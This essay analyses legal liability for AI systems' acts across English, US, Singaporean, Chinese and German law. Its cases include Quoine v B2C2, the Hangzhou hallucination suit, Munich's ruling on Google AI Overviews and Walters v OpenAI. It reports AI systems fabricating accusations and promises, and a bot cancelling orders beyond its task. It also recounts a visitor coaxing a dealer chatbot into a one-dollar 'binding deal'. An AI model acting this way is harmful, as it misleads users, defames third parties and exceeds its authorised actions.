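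For most other deployers and developers, liability for a system's autonomous acts depends largely on whether acts of that kind were foreseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But A&O Shearman report that the taskforce also expects courts to struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous AI liable, especially when several AI agents interact, unless negligence law develops further. These points are compatible because a developer that gives its system more freedom has more reason to expect some harm, but may be less able to predict the particular harm.

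The taskforce also thinks a developer who sends out updates to address risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman found this surprising because it could discourage developers from fixing problems. The firm expects other pressures to outweigh that effect, since failing to update could itself be careless and would make injuries, and so claims, more likely.

The statement is less certain about proof and accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge when claimants cannot prove how an autonomous system's decision caused the damage, according to Law Gazette. English courts have some ways round this. If a defendant kept no useful records, a judge may draw inferences against it or view the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts can also run simulations to test whether different inputs or safeguards would have changed the outcome. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where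 science could not establish the usual causal link, the court accepted that it was enough for the defendant's breach to have materially increased the risk of injury. English courts have not extended that approach beyond personal injury, so it would not yet help a business that lost only money.

For false statements, the taskforce asks whether the company presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. If it did, a court would probably treat the statement as the company's. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as the speaker. A company has a better chance of avoiding responsibility for the accuracy of answers if it labels them as AI-generated and makes clear that nobody has checked them. Avoiding responsibility this way would be hard to reconcile with the taskforce's other suggestion, that a business may implicitly vouch for the facilities on its own website. A customer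 reading a labelled answer on an airline's site could reasonably think that the airline had authorised the chatbot but had not checked the answer. The two suggestions do not settle who should bear the loss then.

An AI's false answer amounts to deceit only if a person intended the AI to produce the falsehood, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. An invented answer that nobody at the company wanted would not normally qualify.

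### The case for treating AI agents like employees

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that the law should treat AI agents as "agents of the person or organization that deploys them", which the taskforce says English law does not do. A company is responsible for its human writers' errors and for contracts that its human agents sign, and a doctor is responsible for dangerously wrong advice. If using software removed that responsibility, they argue, companies would have a reason to replace people with cheaper systems and escape blame for mistakes. They accept that full responsibility could make AI lawyers, doctors and media influencers unprofitable.

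Their examples do not all require a change in agency law. A company that publishes false summaries can be responsible for publishing them, whoever or whatever wrote them. The argument about incentives is much stronger for negligence. If a shop has to pay for a clerk's careless mistake but not for the same mistake by well-tested software, the law gives it a reason to replace the clerk. One reply is that a company can test software far more thoroughly than it can test a person, so judges can expect more testing before they call a deployer careful. That would narrow the difference but not remove it, because negligence law does not require a company to prevent every error, and victims would bear the cost of the rest.

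The employee comparison also doesn't settle whose agent the software would be. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility when a shopping assistant it plans to make with OpenAI buys something the user doesn't want. An assistant that shops on a person's instructions looks more like that person's legal agent than Visa's. Agency law, applied literally, could therefore leave the shopper responsible for the unwanted purchase.

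Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, regard AI programs as technologies that people use, so the people and organisations behind them remain responsible. Because programs have no intentions, Ayres and Balkin would judge their behaviour by objective standards such as reasonable care. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. For example, a company that uses AI to manage clients' money as a trusted adviser would still owe the clients the highest level of care.

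This principle is attractive, but it is ambiguous about what a judge should examine. The judge could ask whether a human doing the same job would have been careless to make the mistake, or whether the company was careless in designing, testing or choosing the software. Ayres and Balkin's treatment of defamation points to the second question. They reject comparing a language model to a negligent journalist and prefer to compare it to a defectively designed product. On that approach, a company that designed its system reasonably could escape liability for an error that would have been careless in a person.

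Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems of delegating work to AI agents, but does not propose applying it to them directly. Kolt warns that applying it naively could make things worse, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much it controls its agent, so an operator might avoid liability by controlling its system less. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Kolt suggests that the rule on negligent training and supervision may be a better model than the rules on scope of authority, but doubts whether its foreseeability requirement suits highly unpredictable systems.

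Kolt also sees a problem with holding specialised AI agents to a higher standard of care than general ones. Large developers might avoid the higher standard by leaving specialised systems to companies with less money to spend on safety.

Desai and Riedl use agency law mainly as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Software interfaces can limit what an AI agent can do, which may be more reliable than threatening it with penalties it cannot feel. They also want developers to train AI agents with the duty of loyalty in mind, so that the software serves its user and avoids conflicts of interest. These measures could prevent harm, but they do not determine who is liable for harm that still occurs.

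### One cancelled order, judged three ways

Suppose a woman orders a £200 battery for her father's portable oxygen machine. She asks the shop's support bot to move the delivery to the next day, but it cancels the order. She later buys the battery elsewhere for £260. Before it arrives, the old battery fails and her father needs hospital treatment. The example assumes that the sales contract gives the father no rights and that the shop owes him a duty of care, though a real shop might dispute that duty.

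If the cancellation is the shop's own act, the shop has broken its contract with the daughter. She can claim the extra £60 without proving carelessness, unless a valid term in the contract excludes the claim. The father's position is less clear, because negligence requires a lack of care as well as an act. A judge might infer carelessness from the cancellation, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* did from a wrong answer. Under the taskforce's approach, the judge would look at the decisions behind the bot, such as whether the shop tested it on requests to change a delivery date.

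If the law treated the bot like an employee, the daughter's claim would be the same, but the father's would be much easier. A clerk who cancels an order when a customer asks to move it has probably been careless, and handling orders is the clerk's job. The shop would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well.

If the bot is a tool, the father must show that the shop used it without reasonable care. He might prove that the shop never tested such requests, or that it let the bot cancel orders without asking the customer to confirm. Mistaken cancellations are an obvious risk and a confirmation step is easy to add, so he would have a good case against many shops. He would probably lose if the shop had tested the bot properly, required confirmation and could not reasonably have expected the failure.

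| Claim | The shop's own act | An employee's wrong | A tool used without care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter's extra £60 | Shop pays for breach of contract | Same | Same |
| Father's injury, careless shop | Shop pays | Shop pays | Shop pays |
| Father's injury, careful shop | Depends on whether the judge examines the mistake or the shop's precautions | Shop pays if the same mistake by a clerk would be careless | Shop probably does not pay |

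Comparing a bot to an employee doesn't always favour the claimant. Suppose a shop's bot misreads a stock report and, without being asked, cancels every order in the region. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares a system's drift from its task to an employee's frolic, and would use the interaction log to find where the departure began. It also applies strict product liability to these cases. A judge who adopted only the frolic comparison could let the shop escape liability because its bot had strayed so far from its task. DeMott's approach avoids this result. The frolic rule also fits software poorly because it depends on separating the employer's business from the employee's private business, and a bot has no private business.

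### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has dealt with part of this problem by statute. The governor approved AB 316 on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", so the ban covers developers, vendors and deployers. Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, so the ban applies to much more than chatbots and AI agents.

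The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning the share of responsibility held by other people or companies.

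In California, the shop could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its support bot had cancelled the order by itself. It could still contest causation by trying to prove that the father would have needed treatment even if the battery had arrived on time. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake, or blame the bot's vendor for a faulty update or the daughter for ignoring a cancellation email.

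A banned argument will sometimes be hard to distinguish from permitted evidence. A company may not argue that its system acted autonomously and so caused the harm instead of the company, but it may argue that the system did something that no test had revealed and no reasonable company would have expected. Much of the same evidence could support either argument, though the second is harder to make because the company has to show what it tested and what it knew.

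Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. It does not create a new claim, make deployers strictly liable or give an AI agent the legal position of an employee. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant was careless. Utah had already passed a similar rule in 2024. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act barred businesses from defending certain consumer protection claims by arguing that generative AI had made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act.

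## Promises and trades made by software

The bans in California and Utah concern harm that a company blames on its software. Contract law faced a similar problem earlier, when businesses began letting computers place and accept orders without anyone watching. If such a deal goes badly, a judge has to decide whether it binds the company. If one side made a mistake, the judge also has to decide whose knowledge of the mistake counts when a program acted for the other side.

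### Contracts that nobody read

In the US, the starting point is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they produced. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing it will complete the order. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

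This rule, in Section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), stops a company from escaping a deal merely because no human reviewed it. A judge must still find an offer and an acceptance, and may still undo the deal for mistake, so not every sentence a program produces is a promise. According to its comments, the Act was meant to remove barriers to electronic commerce, not to be a general law of contract.

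The Act's drafters write that machines "will bind the user of the machine", with or without human review, but they had simple machines in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer sends a supplier an order when it receives information within preset limits. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left judges to interpret the Act with that in mind.

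Section 10 of the Act lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose a customer ordering from an automated shop types 1,000 instead of 100, and the system offers no chance to correct the number. The customer can cancel the order if they report the error promptly, return the goods as the shop reasonably instructs and have not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

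The right covers only errors that a person makes. If the customer sends an AI agent to shop and the AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake, the Act treats the order as the customer's own, and the customer must rely on the general law of mistake. Someone who delegates the shopping therefore has less protection than someone who types the order. (Whether the shop may keep the AI agent off its website is a matter of computer-access law.)

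### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The central issue in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was how the general law of mistake applies to programs. The judges knew of no earlier case that raised this kind of mistake over algorithmic trading.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine accounted for about 98 percent of the market-making trades. A program called Quoter fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's orders. B2C2, an English company, also made markets on the exchange, using software designed almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen.

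Boonen's software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run on an empty order book, so Boonen gave it a fallback price, which the judges call the "deep price". If other orders ran out, the software would offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin. The market rate before the trades was around 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update Quoter to match. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders. Quoine received no error message because the alert was switched off. The remaining orders gradually ran out, and by 19 April the order book was so thin that the exchange's software treated two customers trading with borrowed ether, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available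 price without contacting them. Once the cheaper offers had gone, the best price left was B2C2's fallback price.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine's exchange did not check whether buyers could pay, so it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". With strong encouragement from Pulsar, Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the transfers that day.

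B2C2 sued for breach of contract and breach of trust. Its contract claim relied on Quoine's terms of use, under which filled orders were "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". All five judges held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had posted it without alerting users. The judges also refused to read an unwritten right of cancellation into terms that expressly ruled it out.

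Quoine's remaining defence was that a mistake had invalidated the trades themselves. Quoine was not a party to those contracts, which were between B2C2 and the two customers, but the judges assumed that it could use the defence.

### Why the programmer's knowledge counted

Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a body of law that judges developed to soften the common law, a judge can also set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known of the mistake, provided it also behaved unconscionably.

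Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for four of the five judges, first held that the buyers' mistake was not the kind that supports the common-law defence. They believed they would be buying near the market price because they assumed that the exchange would work properly. The majority regarded this as a mistake about the circumstances, since both programs had produced exactly the prices and orders they were designed to produce. The majority also discussed knowledge because it had left open whether equity might cover a wider range of mistakes.

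Contract law traditionally assumes that two human beings reach an agreement, as Fu notes in a commentary on the case. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so there was no human trader whose state of mind the court could examine. The majority looked instead at Boonen, who had written the program. His software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Its prices therefore followed from his choices, and his state of mind was the closest available substitute.

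The majority considered what the programmer, or anyone running the program, knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. If knowledge gained after programming did not count, a trader could discover a flaw that was causing others to make mistakes, leave its program running and keep the profits.

The question was then whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected to the trial judge's similar approach, arguing that a programmer cannot know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular event.

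The test is still hard to meet. Boonen thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was unlikely but had not ruled it out. The trial judge accepted that he had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not considered how the exchange closed out customers who traded with borrowed money. His email did not help Quoine either, because he sent it after the trades. The majority thought it even counted in his favour, since someone who had planned to profit from a breakdown would be unlikely to have reported one so urgently.

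Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor just before the trades and to consider what they would have agreed. The majority rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

B2C2 won its contract claim, but the Singapore Court of Appeal reversed its trial win on the trust claim. A trust would generally have kept the bitcoin out of reach of Quoine's other creditors if the company became insolvent. The trial judge had relied mainly on Quoine's practice of keeping customers' assets separate from its own, but the Court of Appeal held that separation does not prove an intention to create a trust. The coins in Quoine's storage did not necessarily match its customers' balances, and Quoine bought more when it needed them. Its position was similar to that of a bank, which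 owes its depositors money without keeping particular notes for them. The judges left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust at all.

B2C2 still had a contractual right to the proceeds. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The amount of damages was to be decided later.

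### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed with the majority on most points, including that the buyers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades under the rules of equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the market circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a fundamental error. Boonen's email showed that none could have. Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think B2C2 should gain because nobody was watching when the trades happened around midnight.

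He argued that the majority's approach required unrealistic foresight, because Boonen had to either foresee this particular breakdown or believe that every possible trade at his fallback price would result from a mistake. A human trader offered an absurd price compares it with the market at that moment. The programmer test rules out that comparison, because Boonen had done the relevant programming by June 2016, about ten months before the trades.

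Quoine's carelessness did not change Lord Mance's view. He pointed out that the same breakdown could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He also stressed that nobody had suggested that cancelling the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else. But B2C2's software had resold just under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the transfers, which shows how quickly automated trades can involve other people.

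Lord Mance's answer is fairer when the price is 250 times the market rate. It would be harder to apply at two or three times the rate, because cryptocurrency prices can move sharply and every trader who lost money would have a reason to call the price an obvious error. The majority's rule is more predictable, but it favours traders who never consider why anyone would accept a fallback price over those who do. It also let B2C2 keep a windfall that its own director had recognised within hours as the result of a breakdown.

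In the London case *Tyndaris v. VWM*, an investment manager claimed about $3 million in unpaid fees from an investor whose money it had traded using an AI system. The investor, which had lost more than $20 million in one day in February 2018, counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that the manager had exaggerated what the system could do. The parties settled before trial, so no judge decided how much testing a supplier must do before promoting such a system or how closely a person must supervise its trades.

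### A car for one dollar

The majority's reasoning in *Quoine* depends on the software being deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". A language model often gives different answers to the same question, and nobody writes its individual sentences. Its developer knew nothing about the particular shop using it, and the shop may have given it only a page of instructions, so there may be nobody whose choice explains the price it offers.

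Suppose a US car dealer puts a support bot based on a language model on its website. A visitor tells the bot to agree to everything, then offers one dollar for a car listed at $30,000. The bot replies that they have a binding deal. Something very similar happened to a California Chevrolet dealer in December 2023.

The programmer test is not needed here, because the dealer's side made the mistake and the visitor was a person who knew about it. The dealer would first argue that it never made an offer. Section 14 allows a program to form a contract, but no reasonable customer would take a sentence coaxed out of a support bot as a dealer's decision to sell a car for a dollar. If that argument failed, the dealer could plead mistake. The price is a fundamental term and the visitor knew it was wrong, so the contract would be void under the Singapore rule. US law would probably reach the same result,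 since a party can generally escape a contract for a basic mistake that the other side had reason to know about.

In *Quoine*, the majority treated the buyers' belief that the exchange would work as a mistake about circumstances, and the visitor could argue that the dealer likewise only assumed its bot would work. The dealer's best reply is that B2C2 had chosen its fallback price, whereas nobody at the dealership had chosen one dollar. The majority also wrote that the parties accepted what their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their programmed limits. A dealer that had told its bot never to discuss discounts could show that the deal was outside those limits, which would be harder for a dealer that had left the bot free to bargain.

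The dealer's position is much worse if the price is plausible. Suppose a customer asks about discounts, and the bot makes up a 10 percent offer and confirms a sale at $27,000. That price doesn't look like an error, so if the dealer let the bot quote prices and take orders, the contract probably stands and the dealer loses $3,000.

The programmer test matters when the customer makes the mistake. Suppose a woman agrees to pay $45,000 because she thinks the price includes a second car, and her messages would have made her mistake obvious to any salesperson. The bot accepts her order. Nobody at the dealership has read the conversation, and what the model's developer was thinking during training doesn't help establish whether anyone knew of her mistake.

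The later part of the period in *Quoine* is more useful because it includes what the dealer learned while running the bot. If complaints had shown that the bot was accepting orders from confused customers and the dealer left it running, a judge could find that the dealer knew about this type of mistake. A dealer that never read its complaints or chat logs would not have that knowledge. Equity's test, which is what a reasonable person would have known, could partly solve this problem, but equity also requires unconscionable conduct, and failing to read chat logs may not qualify.

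Lord Mance's test would work better for a language model because it does not depend on what a programmer knew. The judge would read the conversation and ask what a reasonable salesperson would have understood. The uncertainty the test creates also matters less for a car sale than for a trade on an exchange, since a car still on the dealer's lot has not been resold through other markets.

### A chatbot that promised to pay

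A Chinese court has ruled on a promise that a language model wrote on its own. Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), published in the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court, calls it the country's first case over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model makes up.

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university. The app gave him false information about a campus that, according to Sixth Tone, did not exist. When Liang objected, the app repeated the claim and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. Liang then entered admissions information from the university's website. The app's reply admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did so, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app.

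The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* dates the judgment to December 2025, while Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026.

The judges gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a person in Chinese civil law, so it cannot express an intention of its own or act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions. Social expectations and business practice did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. And there was no evidence that the company had ever indicated it would be bound by the model's output.

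The first reason is not enough on its own, because a vending machine is not a person either and people still make contracts through it. The second explains the result better, but it would not protect every deployer. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot does not use it to negotiate, whereas a dealer that lets a bot quote prices and take orders uses it to communicate offers. The third reason would still protect that dealer against the one-dollar sale, though probably not against the 10 percent discount. *Moffatt* did not settle whether a chatbot's answer can bind its deployer as a promise, because the tribunal treated the case as misrepresentation, not contract.

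The judges then considered whether the company was liable for the false information itself. They classified the app as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault. They reasoned that the app had no specific purpose by which to test its quality, that its answers were not normally highly dangerous, and that the company could not sufficiently foresee or control them. They also thought that strict liability could hold back the industry. That last reason is a policy choice, and the claim that the company lacked control is hard to reconcile with the German ruling in the Hamm case, which attributed a chatbot's answers to its deployer partly because the deployer could influence them.

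According to Song and Wu, the judges placed three duties on the company. First, it had to screen strictly for illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty to achieve a result, so that producing illegal content is itself a fault. Second, the company had to warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, with a direct and timely warning where major interests were at stake. Third, it had to use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more accurate. Cheng reads this as a duty of reasonable effort, which a company can fulfil even if some answers are false.

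The company met this standard. It had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and next to the conversation, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The finding on warnings is open to question because choosing a university is arguably a major interest. The judges' own rule requires a direct warning in such cases, and the company gave only a general notice that answers may be wrong.

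Liang would have lost anyway because he gave no evidence of the losses he claimed, which were a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking the facts and pursuing his claim. The judges also found that the false information had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply. Whether a general notice is enough would be a much harder question if an applicant could prove that they had lost a university place because of a chatbot's false deadline.

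## False statements about other people and companies

In the Hangzhou case, Liang himself received the chatbot's false information. AI systems also make false statements about people and companies that never used them, such as claims that someone embezzled money or that a lawsuit was filed. These people and companies cannot sue for misrepresentation, because they did not rely on the statements. Their complaint is that others may have believed the statements.

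### What the claimant has to prove

In the US, defamation is mainly a matter of state law. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court set out the five elements of defamation in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, meaning it tends to damage someone's reputation. The defendant must have published it, meaning communicated it to at least one person other than its subject. It must refer to the claimant, the recipient must be able to understand its damaging meaning, and the claimant must suffer an injury.

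The claimant must also prove fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, even if the defendant bore no ill will. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

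In English defamation law, a claimant generally does not have to prove fault but must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a business, that means serious financial loss. The lawyer Tedone notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) that serious harm is hard to show if only one person saw a chatbot's answer and did not believe it.

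German law gives companies a right to their business reputation, which developed from the constitutional right of personality. A judge weighs this right against the speaker's freedom of expression. Companies normally have to tolerate true statements, even damaging ones, but not false statements of fact. Opinions have more protection, though less if they rest on false factual claims. A company that only wants to stop a statement does not have to prove that the speaker was careless or that the company lost money.

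These laws all distinguish between making a statement and helping people find someone else's. A newspaper that accuses a shop of fraud is responsible for the accusation, while a search engine that links to the article usually has much more protection. Google's AI Overviews, which a generative model writes from web pages and Google displays above the search results, fall somewhere between the two.

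### Two Munich publishers and somebody else's scam

The Munich Regional Court I ruled on such a text on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house, which has 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes technology and history books and magazines under the GeraMond name. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam".

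On 20 January 2026 that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to other companies with a reputation for subscription traps, which get customers to sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it. It also listed the features of the alleged scam and included advice on what to do. Six days later another version added that the business charged for services such as "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never taken place. Both versions cited a law firm's warning about a different business as their first source. The law firm's article did not mention the publishers.

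The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied by email that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and should be liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. The judges rejected this and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The system had answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added its own advice. Above all, none of the linked pages contained the connection with the other companies or the claim that the publishers often changed their names. The judges held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI system and only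 it could influence the algorithms.

The reasoning about invented claims is the stronger part of the ruling, because nobody else could have been the author of those claims. The reasoning about wording and structure would apply far more widely, to nearly every AI summary, including an accurate summary of a false article. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained of missing deliveries and unanswered messages, so some of the accusations may have had a source. The judges still held that Google had made those accusations its own by putting them in words the reviewers had not used.

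### Why Google's usual protections did not apply

In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that search engines need not check pages before listing them and have to act only once notified of a violation that is clear at first glance. The court reasoned that people could not find their way around the internet without search engines, and that a search engine cannot easily investigate what a page claims because it has no contact with the person who wrote it.

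The Munich judges thought neither point applied to overviews. People can find pages through ordinary links, so an overview is convenient but not essential. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it draws on, and it had not done so even after the publishers complained. This account of control is more realistic than the one in the Hamm case, because Google could compare a summary with its listed sources, perhaps automatically, before anyone complains. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence.

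Google also relied on the 2013 autocomplete ruling that Aesthetify had tried to use. Under that ruling, a search engine had to act only after it learned of a violation. The Munich judges distinguished autocomplete, which suggests a question, from an overview, which gives an answer.

They then considered what would happen to the publishers if Google had the same protection for overviews. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the accusations. Google would not have to act unless the violation was obvious, so someone harmed by a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove would have nobody to sue.

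Google also lost the protection of the EU's Digital Services Act, which shields a company that merely hosts other people's content until it knows that the content is illegal, because the judges held that Google was doing more than hosting. They were willing to consider requiring the provider of an AI overview to check a statement only after a complaint, but left the point open because the publishers had complained twice. They refused to limit the duty to check to obvious violations.

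### Checking the links, and a text that has changed

At the hearing Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered with a rule from German press law about people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that can be understood by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page.

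This answer does not depend on how much the public trusts AI, unlike the Hamm judges' answer to the same argument. It leaves a provider some room to avoid liability by putting a clear warning in the text itself, but probably not much, since the judges also said that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it.

Google also said the original overviews no longer appeared. Later versions included a warning not to confuse the business with the dubious companies. This did not help Google because, like Aesthetify, it had not signed an undertaking. Also, by Google's own account the overviews vary, so the old accusations could return.

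### What the Munich judges refused, and the order they made

The judges refused two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned the statement that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection business. That statement was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they had not. Google did have to prove the more serious accusations, and anonymous reviews were not enough. The second request concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in dubious ways. Neither overview contained that claim, and although readers might have inferred it, the court could not forbid them to do so.

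The judges treated the statement that the business was known for dubious practices as an opinion, because it mixed fact and judgement. The opinion lost its protection because it rested mainly on the false connection with the other companies. The judges accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave that freedom less weight here because an algorithm had produced the opinion and Google offered the feature mainly as a business. Security Management (2026), a trade magazine, slightly overstated the ruling when it reported that the judges had denied AI statements free speech protection.

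The interim order forbids Google from repeating eight accusations against the parent company and seven against the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is not limited to Germany. Google must pay 80 percent of the court costs and each publisher 10 percent. The publishers had not asked for damages. According to Security Management, Google said that it would appeal and that the decision was not yet final.

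### Other German rulings

The Munich ruling came after two decisions from September 2025. The Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, when it is funded by donations. The order supports the Munich result, but the claimant had an easier case because Grok posts publicly from its own account. The Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, but the surgeon who had sued lost because the overview was not false.

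LG Berlin II (2026) took a very different view of AI search on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company sought an interim order against a search engine operator whose AI overview and AI chat mode named cheap imitations of the company's perfumes. It claimed trademark infringement and unfair competition. The court refused the order, and the company has to pay the costs.

Under EU trademark law, the search company would be liable only if it used the trademarks in its own commercial communication and controlled that use. The Berlin judges held that it did neither. They reasoned that users understand that an AI text summarises search results and do not expect the search company to write its own content. They also found that the company had no decisive influence on the answer, which depended on what other people had published. The unfair competition claim failed mainly because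 a search company and a perfume company are not competitors.

The different legal tests explain part of the contrast with Munich, since a company can be responsible for a sentence without using the trademark in it to sell anything. The perfume company also did not complain that the system had invented the imitations, which were on sale. But the Berlin judges thought that users see an overview as a summary of other people's pages, while the Munich judges thought it was Google's own answer. They also disagreed about whether the operator of a search engine influences what its AI writes. The Berlin description is hard to apply to an overview that contains accusations found on none of the linked pages, so the Munich approach is better in such cases. It is less clear which court is right about an overview that accurately repeats somebody else's false accusation.

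### Walters v. OpenAI

The first US case to reach a decision on the evidence was a clear win for OpenAI. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious. He knew within about 90 minutes that it was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

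Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's answer as a statement of "actual facts". ChatGPT had repeatedly warned that it could be wrong, the lawsuit he had asked about was more recent than its training data, and he knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces the main passages of the ruling.

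Cason also found that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce false statements. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since any company operating a language model would be liable for its mistakes, whatever care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters called no expert to rebut this. Cason also classified Walters as a public figure, who had to prove actual malice.

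Finally, Walters had suffered no loss and admitted it under questioning. Without a request for a retraction, punitive damages were not available either.

The negligence ruling in OpenAI's favor leaves room for similar claims. Walters lost partly because he lacked evidence, and a claimant with a good expert might show that other companies check names against sources or block unsupported accusations of crime. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

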